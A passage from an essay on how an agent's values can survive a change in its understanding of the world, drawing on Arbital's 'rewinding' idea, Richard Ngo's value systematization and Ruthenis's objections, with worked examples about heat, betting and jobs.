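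Revising the distorted customs seems the best response, but the family has to know which ones they are. If its records show that the sharing began in a famine and that people credited the ancestors only later, the sharing has a reason that doesn't depend on the ancestors. If the rule against daughters began with a priest's report of what the ancestors wanted, it has lost its only support. A family that remembers the customs but not how they began can't tell which to revise.

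Arbital calls a similar method "rewinding". Suppose people liked warmth, came to believe it was a fluid called caloric, and built a moral theory about the goodness of caloric. When physicists discover that warmth is particle motion instead, it makes more sense for these people to return to their liking for warmth and apply it to particle motion than to value whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Someone who defined goodness as God's will and then stopped believing in God could similarly return to the moral feelings that came before the definition.

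Returning to the feeling a value came from isn't always possible or wise. Arbital describes hypothetical aliens born with a feeling that whatever their all-knowing Hive Queen commands is right. If they learn that she isn't all-knowing, they have no earlier feeling to return to, but they might accept commands from a queen who merely knows a lot. By contrast, a woman who believes in private property can probably keep her whole theory after learning that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air, because the theory never depended on a mistake about atoms.

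A value can also be worth keeping even if it came from a mistaken belief. Christian theology, including the belief that God created all souls equal, seems to have helped people come to oppose slavery. Someone who discarded every value that came from a factual mistake might lose the principle that every thinking being has rights. But keeping every explicit moral theory would preserve many cruel or incoherent ones, and Arbital leaves open where to draw the line.

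### Which values survive?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked which human values would fit naturally into a much more sophisticated ontology, and worried that few would. Most began as rough rules for satisfying innate drives, and such rules tend not to hold up once people understand them better. One of his examples was dislike of betting. Betting is a distinct activity in everyday life, but in a theory of decisions under uncertainty every action is a kind of bet, and it is hard to object to every action.

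A critic answered that the everyday category is still good, since buying groceries, unlike gambling in a casino, carries little risk for a moderate reward. This is convincing, because learning that betting belongs to a wider category doesn't erase the differences within it. The argument would be less convincing for "one person, one vote", because copying removes the boundary between one person and another.

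Ruthenis argued that real values survive any change of ontology, and suggested that this might be what defines them. On this view, anyone who stops objecting to betting had cared about something related, such as prudence, or had used the objection as a rule of thumb. This definition can't be wrong, because whatever a person gives up is counted as never having been a real value. An agent in the middle of a crisis therefore can't use it to decide what to keep. A stable value can also be useless for choosing between plans. Another participant described a robot that values only conscious pleasure and learns that its universe can't contain any. The robot's value hasn't changed, but every plan now scores zero. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to such an agent.

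In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) described how an agent's values might change even if it discovers nothing new about the things it values. An agent *systematises* its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as physicists learned to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. It has to balance simplicity against "conservatism", which means preserving what it valued before. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on welfare, put simplicity first and accept some conclusions that other people find repugnant. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it helps.

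Ruthenis objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values with a simpler summary of them. It may want to know what its values imply about large-scale events, and for that it can use an average:

$$u'(e)=\mathbb{E}[\,u(x)\mid e\,],$$

where $e$ is a large-scale state, such as the condition of the economy, and $x$ stands for the details underneath. Suppose an agent scores one point each if Alice and Bob have jobs. If each has a 95% chance of a job in a boom and 80% in a slump, a boom is worth 1.9 points and a slump 1.6. The agent should therefore generally favour booms, but it should oppose one that closes Alice's factory. An agent that forgot why it favoured booms would welcome that one too. Ruthenis thought this kind of forgetting explains much of the systematising that people do.

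Ngo agreed that forgetting plays a part, but thought the original values are often too vague to go back to. Before Darwin, people had a muddled notion that animals fit their surroundings, and his theory changed that notion rather than just adding to it. Similarly, someone with rules against lying and causing harm may have no way to decide what counts as lying or what to do when the rules conflict. A broader principle provides a way to decide, but it also changes the rules. The two positions are compatible, because Alice's job is definite enough to check against, while "honour" may not be. An agent should therefore keep the original value wherever it is still clear enough to settle the case. Ngo called the whole account very speculative.

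The account also implies that changing an agent's ontology can affect which values prevail, because how simple a value is depends on the concepts the agent already uses. "Do what God wants" is an odd value for someone whose world-model has no gods. Ngo expected even a superintelligent AI to keep concepts at many scales, so "human flourishing" might remain fairly simple for it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) is less hopeful about everyday concepts. The essay argues that an agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating between its physics and a rough human idea of bent wire, so in a long competition it could lose to agents that pursue intelligence and power directly. An agent that had rescued the concept of human happiness would have to do the same kind of translation. However, the essay does not measure how much work this takes, and an agent could limit the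 work by translating once and reusing the result. The essay also names evidence that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their training targets intact through major changes of ontology.

### "As if you had always known it"

Arbital suggests a way to recognise a good rescue. The right translation is probably whatever you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever suggested you should be upset about it. This test works well for heat, because a child who always knew that heat is particle motion would enjoy a warm fire like anyone else.

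It works less well for chillies and fireplaces, because the answer depends on upbringing. English speakers call both "hot", while Spanish speakers call a fire *caliente* and a chilli *picante*. A child could grow up knowing all the facts in either language, and might or might not come to value the two as one thing.

The condition that nobody suggested being upset also accounts for much of the result, because it removes the influences that might have made the agent indifferent. It therefore can't be independent evidence against becoming indifferent. Growing up calmly with an idea doesn't make it right, either. Children in slave societies took slavery for granted, and many of them knew every relevant fact about the people they saw enslaved.

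Asking what people would value if they had always known the truth may also leave out values they reached through a mistake. If belief in equal souls helped produce the idea of equal rights, someone who had always known that belief was false might never have arrived at the idea. Asking instead whether people today would recoil from the result has the opposite bias, toward values they already hold. Arbital notes that ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people thought little of a glorious death in battle.

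For some agents the question may have no answer. In another of Conitzer's stories, a human council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The members disagree, and the ants can't settle the dispute. An ant that understood relativity would differ so much from any real ant that its wishes might be no guide to what real ants want.

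Engineers could run a version of this test on an AI, which nobody can do with a person's childhood. If they kept the human judgements that taught the agent its values, they could train a second agent on them with the new concepts from the start. Comparing the two agents' choices would show where the old concepts had influenced the first agent's choices. But the people who made those judgements hadn't grown up with the new concepts. If they had never been asked to choose between a chilli and a fireplace, both agents would have to guess, and might guess the same way.
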